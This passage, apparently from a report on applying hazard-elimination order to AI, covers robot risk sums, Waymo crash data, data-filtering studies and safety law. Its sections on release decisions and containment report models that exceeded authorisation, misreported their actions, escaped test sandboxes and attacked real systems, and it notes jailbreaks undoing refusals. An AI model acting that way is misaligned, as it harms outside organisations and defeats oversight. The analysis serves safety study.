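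In this calculation, slowing the robot down reduces the harm but not the likelihood of the hazard. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so at a third of the speed the robot has a ninth of the energy. The real effect is less certain. A slower robot can stop in a shorter distance, which gives the detector more time to notice someone, but it also spends three times as long in the corridors, so people may meet it more often. Energy is also only one measure of harm. A frail patient could break a hip after a light push, and a slow robot with a strong motor could still pin someone against a wall.

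None of the five designs eliminates the hazard. The hospital could combine them, since a slow robot with two sensors can also use a separate corridor.

### What the sums leave out

The table compares hazardous events and energy, but leaves out delivery time and the price of each design. At 1.5 metres a second, a robot takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds to make a 300-metre trip. At 0.5 metres a second, it takes ten minutes, so the hospital might need three robots instead of one. If the robots also carried urgent blood samples, the delay would itself be a hazard. On price, a new corridor would cost far more than a sensor.

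A design can also move risk from one group to another. The separate corridor protects patients and visitors, but cleaners and technicians still have to enter it. If one technician makes all 20 entries, that person faces 0.02 hazardous events a year, twenty times as many as a visitor who met the robot once in the old corridors. The total risk has fallen by 98%, but one person now bears all the remaining risk. The hospital could reasonably accept this if the technician can switch the robot off before entering. It should calculate the risk for the most exposed person as well as the total.

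A substitute can cause harm that nobody considered when comparing the designs. Hendershot describes early refrigerators that used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s, manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to eliminate these hazards. CFCs later turned out to damage the environment, and countries have been phasing them out. Some newer refrigerators again use a flammable substance, isobutane, but as little as 120 grams of it.

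Sometimes the new hazard is easier to predict. In another of Hendershot's examples, water-based paint removes the fire hazard of solvents, but microorganisms can grow in it, so manufacturers have to add a chemical that kills them. Substitutions in software can have similar side effects. If an agent works on a separate copy of a company's order records, it cannot destroy the originals, but customers' addresses can now leak from the copy too.

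### The human risk that returns without the AI

The hospital's calculation leaves out the risks of working without the robot. Porters would push the trolleys instead, and they might hit a patient or injure their backs. Removing an AI component often brings back the human errors it had replaced, so designers have to estimate those as well.

Driverless cars provide an unusual amount of evidence on this point. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had travelled 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they were involved in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

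| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Among crashes between vehicles, the cars did best at junctions, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. They had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which made up about half of the injury crashes that remained.

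Waymo calculates the benchmark from police records of human crashes on similar roads, adjusted for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The company's own researchers used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article that covers 56.7 million miles. For injury crashes, Waymo also adds the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this addition, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

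Waymo has an interest in these results, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which Haddon once led, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that the study covered 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes.

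The results varied widely between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people did, although the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but a city council could get a very different impression depending on which it saw.

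Both comparisons have limits. During the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The cars also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are on board. Deaths are too rare to compare. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect about three deaths if humans had driven the distance Waymo has covered.

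Critics also object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Some of those cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the comparison may therefore mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. The right comparison depends on what passengers would otherwise use. If they would drive a new car with good emergency braking, Waymo's advantage is probably smaller than 82%. Koopman objects that such totals can serve as publicity and play down rare failures and traffic jams. The San Francisco power failure, for example, would hardly affect a count of injuries.

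Raw crash counts can also make the cars look worse than they are. Infobae reports that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, but the reporting rules count any physical contact. In 41% of the company's collisions with vehicles or objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile an hour.

The evidence suggests that banning Waymo's cars from a city would lead to more injuries if their passengers went back to driving. It does not show the same for other companies' cars, or for roads where Waymo has little experience. A good average safety record also does not excuse a company for leaving a hazard it could fix. A fleet that crashes far less often than human drivers could still have a fault like the one that made Cruise's car drag a pedestrian. Comparison with humans helps people decide whether to use an AI component at all, but not whether the company has done enough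 about a particular hazard.

### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people whom the work may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts take the meaning of this phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of an underground road gave way. An employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In court, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

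The word "grossly" tilts the test towards safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, a company would reject any measure that cost more than the harm it prevented. Under the British test, it must still adopt the measure if the cost is only somewhat higher.

To illustrate this with the delivery robot, suppose that one hazardous event in ten injures somebody, the hospital values preventing an injury at $20,000, and the robot will work for ten years.

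| Measure | Hazardous events avoided a year | Value over ten years | Cost | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | 0.94 | $18,800 | $30,000 | 1.6 |
| Separate corridor instead | 0.98 | $19,600 | $2 million | About 100 |
| Separate corridor as well as the second sensor | 0.058 | About $1,170 | $2 million | About 1,700 |

The hospital should fit the second sensor, even though it costs more than the injuries it would prevent. It need not build the corridor. There is no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but the corridor's ratio of 100 is hard to defend as reasonable, and regulators expect more effort where the risk is greater. If the hospital were still being designed and the corridor added only $50,000 to the cost of the building, the ratio would be about 2.6, and the hospital would have a much weaker case for leaving the corridor out.

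The test fits well with the ordered strategy because designers first look for a way to eliminate the hazard, then use the test to decide when a less effective measure is acceptable. It also differs from dividing a fixed budget between hazards, because an employer cannot justify leaving one hazard unaddressed by saying it spent the money on another.

Some risks are unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce them. The National Academies' committee uses "tolerable risk" for the highest level that society accepts in a given setting, which differs between a commercial flight and a military one in the same aircraft. The Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any passenger would today. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested limiting the annual risk of death to roughly 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. The committee considers a system safe once its risk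 is below the tolerable level, but in Britain an employer below the limit must still make any further reduction that is reasonably practicable.

Other laws give cost less weight. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. Cost alone would therefore be a weak reason for a company selling an AI diagnostic tool there to leave a risk unreduced.

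### Why invented failure rates mislead

A company can appear to justify omitting almost any safety measure by changing one number in its analysis. If the robot's manufacturer claimed that the detector missed only one person in 100,000, the value of the second sensor would fall from $18,800 to $188, and its cost would look grossly disproportionate. The hospital therefore has to ask how the manufacturer arrived at that figure.

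Claims of very low failure rates for AI components deserve particular suspicion. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, while safety standards for conventional software allow for critical systems that fail less than once in a billion. The committee thinks that learning from data alone cannot close this gap.

An error rate on test images is also not a rate of hazardous events. Suppose a detector misses a person in 5% of images and takes ten images as the robot approaches. If the misses were independent, it would miss the person in all ten about once in ten trillion approaches. But a patient lying on the floor looks much the same in all ten. If the detector does not recognise people lying down, it may miss every such patient, and the rate of hazardous events then depends on how often patients fall in the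 robot's path. Testing only on images of people standing up would not reveal this.

Engineers have trouble testing learned components in every kind of situation because the kinds are hard to specify. The committee explains that any two camera images differ in a vast number of pixels, so it is hard to define which situations the training data cover. Developers also often reuse data collected for another purpose. Existing models are poor at recognising when a new image is unlike anything in their training data.

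Multiplying several doubtful failure rates makes the estimate even less reliable. In 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Leveson notes that none of the plant's main defences was working at the time, including the equipment for cleaning, burning off and cooling the gas and several warning instruments. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made this seem practically impossible. She attributes the failures to engineering and management decisions with common causes. Similarly, a robot manufacturer in a hurry might cut short the tests of both sensors.

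Leveson adds that analysts who have no probability for a design flaw or a bad management decision often leave it out or make up a number. She argues that if they knew enough about the flaw to measure it, they would do better to fix it.

Designers can sometimes compare designs even when one of the numbers is uncertain. The detector's miss rate appears in every row of the hospital's first table, so it does not affect the ranking. Whether the detector misses one person in 1,000 or one in 20, the corridor leads to about a third as many hazardous events as the second sensor. This ratio depends on how often staff enter the corridor, which the hospital can count, and on how often both sensors fail together, which it can explore with staged tests.

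The miss rate determines whether the better design is good enough. At one miss in 1,000, the corridor would have a hazardous event every 50 years, but at one in 20 it would have one every year. To measure the rate, the hospital could run the robot with an attendant who can stop it, and count the misses. It would need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support the figure of one in 1,000, which would take three years. If an update changed how the detector recognises people, the hospital would have to start the count again.

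## Applying the order to general-purpose AI models

Unlike a hospital that uses a delivery robot, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know everything it will be used for. The developer also often cannot remove a dangerous ability without removing a useful one. For example, a model that can explain how viruses infect cells might help one person design a vaccine and another start an epidemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that such models are useful because they acquire broad knowledge and abilities from their training data, but that some kinds of data contribute far more than others to the dangerous abilities.

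Two hazards need separate treatment. One is that the model gives working instructions to a person who wants to cause harm. The other is that a model acting as an agent does something outside its task, such as entering a computer system that nobody asked it to enter. The table sorts the usual measures into the three stages.

| Stage | Measure | How the hazard can remain or return |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Not training or not releasing the model | The company still uses it internally, or another company releases a similar one |
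| Elimination | Withholding a tool, such as internet access | A user carries out the model's suggestions by hand |
| Elimination | Filtering dangerous knowledge from the training data | A user gives the model a document that contains the knowledge |
| Reduction | Training the model to refuse | A user finds wording that gets past the refusal |
| Reduction | Classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers | The classifier does not recognise the request |
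| Reduction | Monitoring | The harm happens before anyone looks |
| Reduction | Restricting access to vetted users | Somebody steals a vetted user's account |
| Damage minimisation | Containment in an isolated environment | The environment has a way out |
| Damage minimisation | Revoking access | The user has already downloaded the model |
| Damage minimisation | Incident response | Nobody notices the incident |

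Refusal training belongs to the second stage however well it works, because the model still contains the information it is trained to withhold. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that removing an ability from a trained model is extremely hard. Users can restore a suppressed ability with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the safeguards) or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

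The choice of stage matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run and alter the model on their own computer, and the developer can no longer filter its use with a classifier, monitor how people use it or withdraw it. Users can also undo refusal training, so the developer has to deal with a hazard before publishing the weights.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge from training data

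In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a dangerous subject from a language model's training data keeps the model from learning it. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used all the data for one model and filtered versions for the others. Their fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons was the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that covers topics such as the genetic engineering of viruses.

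To build the filter, a language model drew a list of terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. A simple program then flagged training documents that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and cleared nearly half. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

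WMDP-Bio scores can overstate a model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format that never presented the options side by side. In this format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

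The researchers then attacked the finished models and compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

| Attack | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on texts about the dangerous subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way far sooner |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text | Remains ignorant | Soon recovers the knowledge |
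| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Mostly fails to answer |
| Fine-tuning together with such a passage | Answers well | Answers well |

The result for ordinary text matters most, because a company could accidentally undo circuit breaking by fine-tuning a model on its own documents. Circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the model, whereas the model trained on filtered data has little of it to recover.

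Resistance for 10,000 steps is limited protection, because the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training texts, since the WMDP tests and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were also small and had not been trained as chatbots, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much a filtered frontier model could work out for itself.

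### How the knowledge comes back

Filtering the training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had another model write a question about each. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such texts itself, so a developer who filters the training data and then connects the model to the internet may restore access to much of the information the filter removed.

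O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the text could also read it without the model's help. This limits the danger when a single document contains the answer, but less so when the answer requires finding and combining 20 papers, which a capable model does much faster than a novice.

Whether filtering counts as elimination therefore depends on how the hazard is worded. If the hazard is "the model supplies dangerous knowledge from memory", a perfect filter eliminates it, and a real filter comes close. If the hazard is "someone gets working instructions with the model's help", filtering only makes it less likely, because a filtered model can still use knowledge that it is given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their weights private train a model without the dangerous knowledge and let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that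 knowledge.

### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document may contain a dangerous passage, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They either stopped the model from learning to predict these tokens or replaced them with a placeholder. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a related subject the model should retain.

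An unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth as much computing as the largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, to become equally good at predicting medical text. With whole documents removed instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, which counters the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

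The factor of 7,000 would not be enough for a very large model. If a developer used a million times as much compute as Rathi and Radford used for their largest model, the same factor would still leave the filtered model knowing as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 140 times the compute of that largest model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, which would help, but their models were all small.

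Filtering out medical knowledge also limits the model's uses. A hospital could not use it to draft medication orders, because the filter removed the knowledge that task requires. A developer could train one model with medical knowledge and another without it, but would then have to control who gets the first.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tries to avoid this drawback by leaving the hazardous knowledge in the model. The method trains the model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. When the developer hosts the model, only the developer's server can add the marker. The paper warns of the risk if someone bypasses this restriction. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer could insert the marker, so the method offers little protection once the weights are public.

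Filtering training data is also better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. They suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn how a virus is modified, but not to become rude or compliant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Developers therefore cannot rely on filtering to stop an agent from exceeding its instructions.

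Another objection concerns who chooses what to remove. *Position* (2026) argues that censors can also use the tools of AI safety. They can use a list of keywords to delete a historical event from a model's knowledge, or a classifier to delete a viewpoint. Someone who alters public data can even affect other companies' models without their developers' knowledge. Developers therefore have good reason to publish what they filter, but few have done so in any detail. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) at least names sexual content and personal data among the material its developers removed, and leaves filters for individual harms for later.

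### Systems that answer but do not act

If filtering cannot remove a tendency to exceed instructions, developers could try to build a system that pursues no goals. Machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued for this in 2025 because a very capable agent may acquire goals its developers never intended, and may then resist correction because being switched off would prevent it from achieving those goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories that fit the observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) mentions the proposal among ways to prevent people from losing control of AI.

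In this order, the approach counts as substitution. It would eliminate the hazard that the system acts against its operators to reach a goal of its own, if the system really has no goals. Training a model to answer accurately does not prove that it has none, and the 2025 paper sets out a research plan but no working system to test.

Even a system without goals can become part of an agent. A short program could prompt it for the command most likely to achieve some aim, run that command, feed back the result and repeat. The program would reintroduce the hazard, much as the sawmill's grading model regained control of the saw. The operator would have to prevent the system's answers from triggering actions automatically. The system could still give a user instructions for making a pathogen, so it would also need filtering or refusals.

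The strongest practical objection is that many customers want a system that does work for them, not one that only answers questions. If they buy an agent elsewhere, the hazard moves to another company. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using their system as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. This would keep the agents useful, but the guardrail is a monitor, so it belongs to the second stage.

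### Deciding not to release a model

A developer who finds a hazard too late to design it out can still withhold the model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters. The model was supposed to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with less human help. In internal tests, it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do or report accurately what it had done.

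These two faults are especially bad together. A user can often repair the damage when an agent goes too far, but only if the agent reports it. OpenAI could have released the model with more monitoring or more requests for approval, but withholding it ensured that no customer would depend on those controls.

The decision had a drawback, since OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding tasks less often. It also left customers with the previous version. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than that version, which suggests that the earlier model showed some too. The decision eliminated the hazard only for people outside OpenAI, because the company still has the model.

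Stopping a training run goes further, because the more capable model is never created. But a pause eliminates a hazard only while it lasts, so the conditions for ending it matter as much as the decision to start it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped its cybersecurity tests in July 2026 after discovering that some had gone wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company lifted its pause on external tests of unreleased models at the end of August, before its investigation was complete. It had announced changes to containment, monitoring and the rules for outside testers. Whether it resumed too early depends on how well those changes work.

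### Containment that was assumed but absent

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Because models that were supposed to be isolated could reach the internet, they gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six runs. One of the models was an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Withholding a model from the public therefore does not protect the public from harm caused by testing it.

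According to the instructions, the model had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment, and neither company knew. Like the lights on the Air Force's control panel, the statement reflected what people had intended rather than the actual state of the equipment. It also made matters worse, because the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

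Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. This is reasonable only if the containment works. Containment was the main safeguard here, and nobody had checked it. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

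Reading a sample of the records would probably not have revealed the fault, because only six of the 141,006 runs were affected. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. Testing the containment is much easier. Before each run, a program on the test machine could try to reach several outside addresses, and an interlock could prevent the run from starting if any attempt succeeded. A machine with no physical connection to an outside network would be better still.

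Such a check would not have been enough in OpenAI's case. Its test environment was isolated, but its models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. When a model is good at finding software flaws, the software that contains it is an active control under attack, so somebody has to watch for escapes and have the authority to stop the tests at the first one.

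In a third case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model access to the live internet for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. Because the model was not isolated from the internet, any limits had to come from its own behaviour and from the people supervising it.

The models' behaviour proved an unreliable second safeguard. In Anthropic's three incidents, one model carried on after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. Another model's reasoning raised that possibility and then explained it away. Only the newest model stopped, and later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. A month later, ITPro reports, it also named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning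 and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic wrote in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a test in which the environment is deliberately misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution. The test measures the model's restraint after containment has failed, when that restraint would matter.

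### What STPA studies of loss of control found

Incidents like these are small examples of what AI researchers call loss of control. Barrett and colleagues found that researchers use the term for everything from a present-day system that operates outside its limits to AI that permanently disempowers humanity. Some count loss of control as a harm in itself. Under Leveson's definitions, it is usually a hazard and not yet a loss.

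Barrett and colleagues used STPA to list the characteristics of AI that could cause problems in each part of a control loop, as prompts for engineers. They applied this framework to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The framework covers a single, simple control loop. It doesn't address whether developers should train or deploy more capable systems at all, so engineers who use it have to ask that first-stage question separately.

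*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* examined a more specific case, an AI company whose own coding agent can change the company's software. The researchers reconstructed a typical company from public documents. They wrote three constraints for each hazard, which correspond closely to prevention, return to a safe state and recovery from a loss. If the hazard is that an agent has more permissions than its task needs, for instance, the company must:

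- give the agent only the permissions that its current task requires;
- detect any excess permissions and revoke them before the agent uses them;
- if the agent has used them and caused a loss, cancel any passwords it obtained, delete any accounts it created and restore the settings it changed.

One of the study's main findings is that a safety team may give the right command to stop an agent but give it too late, because the warning was delayed or the company's decision procedure took too long. In the documents, human review typically comes about 30 minutes after a session ends, while some agents work for hours or days. If an agent does something harmful one hour into an eight-hour session, the reviewer will see it seven and a half hours later, too late for a stop command to limit the damage. To make the command useful, the company would have to monitor sessions as they run or break long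 tasks into shorter ones.

The published frameworks name a body that can allow the company to use a model internally before an audit is complete. They also mention the ability to pause or restrict a model, but do not specify who has the authority to do so. Someone may well have this authority, and the decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies do stop projects. But in an emergency, staff lose time if they first have to find out who can decide.

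Safeguards can also weaken together without any of them breaking. The same internal policies set the agent's permissions, the rules for human review and the sensitivity of the monitoring. If managers under pressure to work faster relax all three a little, the result is a common-cause failure. An upgrade can suddenly have a similar effect if the more capable model runs under monitoring that engineers tuned for its predecessor.

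These findings describe what could happen at a company with this structure. The researchers had no operational data, so they did not confirm that any of it occurs, and they used language models to suggest many of the scenarios. Some of their suggestions are still easy to try. For example, they expect a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code to look for what the explanation describes and miss what it leaves out. A company could show reviewers the code first and record whether they find more errors.

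## Checking that the order was followed and keeping it in force

A finished design rarely shows whether its designers followed the order. A delivery robot with two sensors and an emergency stop may be the best that anyone could build, or its designers may never have looked for a way to eliminate the hazard. An assessor has to reconstruct the designers' choices from documents. Standards and laws affect which documents exist and how good the reasons in them must be.

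### What the standards and laws require

MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard, binds a company only when a contract includes it. It separates elimination from the other stages more sharply than the European texts do. Engineers give each hazard a probability level from A ("frequent") to E ("improbable"). In 2012 the Department of Defense added level F for hazards that no longer exist, and training, warnings or protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level. For hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, the standard also advises against relying on such measures alone.

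Under the standard, a contractor "shall" identify possible measures, estimate how far each would reduce the risk, and record the results. But it only "should" eliminate the hazard if possible, and otherwise reduce the risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". A contractor can therefore reject every design that would eliminate the hazard as too expensive and still comply, provided it has recorded the alternatives and the responsible official accepts the remaining risk. For the two highest levels of risk, a representative of the system's users must agree before the official accepts it.

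The standard still has no guidance written for AI. The cover letter of a 2021 draft revision called the existing guidance in this area "woefully lacking" (quoted in Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). The amendments made in September 2023 mainly concern harm to civilians, and one rewords a section to make it contractually binding (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). By October 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition still needed approval (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *MIL-STD-882E*). A U.S. Air Force supplement of May 2026 still refers to the order in the 2023 version.

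Engineers can apply the standard's software rules to AI, but with difficulty. They grade each software function by how much control it has and how severe an accident could be, and the grade determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. At the highest grade they have to analyse the code, which reveals little about a learned model. Green describes a proposal by Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, for 14 tasks that would suit AI functions better. The tasks are spread over five stages, from requirements to testing.

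The EU's 2006 machinery directive, and the 2023 regulation due to replace it in January 2027, require manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible" through design, then add protective measures, then inform users of the remaining risks. ISO 12100, a machinery standard whose draft revision appeared in 2025, sets out the same three steps in more detail. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers who follow an edition the EU has formally recognised can presume that their machines meet the legal requirements it covers.

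The new regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes through machine learning. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space, and the risk assessment must include hazards that could emerge as their behaviour changes.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, puts safe design first, protective measures second, and safety information and training third. It also requires manufacturers to verify that each measure works and check whether it creates new hazards. The EU's medical device regulation makes a similar order a legal requirement.

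The EU AI Act has its own version of this order for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, begins with "elimination or reduction" of risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It then lists controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, followed by information and, where appropriate, training for the organisations that use the system. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

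These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Engineers who want to use AI in a safety function can also consult ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI that contains guidance but no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that engineers can assess with existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It also sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety. Components that make decisions within a safety function need the most scrutiny, while those separated so well that they cannot affect safety need the least, so designers have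 a practical reason to look for such a separation.

### How much room the qualifiers leave

The phrase "as far as possible" can mean different things in different laws. The preamble to the 2006 machinery directive lets manufacturers take economic requirements into account, so the phrase does not oblige them to reduce risk at any price. The European Commission has read it more strictly for medical devices.

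*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the European Commission objected in 2010 that ISO 14971 let manufacturers weigh cost against safety, and how the European version of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify medical devices reported that it was no longer clear when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. As a result, an assessor who reads the official file may never see the real reason a manufacturer rejected a safer design.

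A strict reading does not require measures that defeat the purpose of a device. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite ISO's example of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power would reduce the risk of burns, but below a certain level the unit would no longer work. ISO's guidance also distinguishes safety measures that would make a device too expensive for anyone to buy from those the manufacturer would merely prefer not to pay for.

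The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" and wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The final text includes "as far as technically feasible" but not "reasonably judged", and legal scholars disagree about whether it allows companies to weigh costs.

Read literally, "technically feasible" does not allow a provider to consider cost. However, another paragraph limits the whole article to risks that a provider may "reasonably" reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and what is reasonable could depend on cost. A provider might also argue that the article does not cover a risk nobody can reasonably reduce, although such a risk may be the best reason not to sell the system.

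The second sensor for the hospital's delivery robot would cost $30,000 and prevent injuries valued at $18,800. Britain's test would require it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The table shows the outcome for the robot under each of the other texts.

| Text | Qualifier on design measures | Could the maker leave out the sensor because of its cost? |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | "Within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance" | Yes, if the responsible official accepts the remaining risk |
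| EU machinery directive | "As far as possible", with regard to economic requirements | Perhaps, if the price is unreasonable for such a machine |
| EU medical device regulation | "As far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk | No, if the Commission's strict reading applies |
| EU AI Act | "In as far as technically feasible" | Unsettled |

Article 9 requires elimination or reduction through the design of the AI system. The separate corridor is part of the building, so a robot maker could meet this requirement without ever suggesting one, and the hospital has to consider it. All three European texts put elimination and reduction in the same step, so an assessor should ask about elimination separately.

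### An assessor's procedure

An assessor can start with the most severe hazards and ask five questions about each.

1. **Which designs would have eliminated the hazard?** The designers should be able to produce several, including one without the AI component. Notes from before they settled on a design are better evidence than a list they wrote for the assessment.
2. **Why did they reject each one?** A good reason contains a fact that somebody can check, such as the 1.1-metre doors that ruled out a wide base for the Space Shuttle robot. "Impractical" is not enough. The designers should also write down what would make them reconsider.
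3. **What does each control assume?** For every control, the designers should complete the sentence "This works only if...". If two controls depend on the same condition, they may fail together. The U.S. Air Force supplement requires assumptions to be conservative and their justification to be clear.
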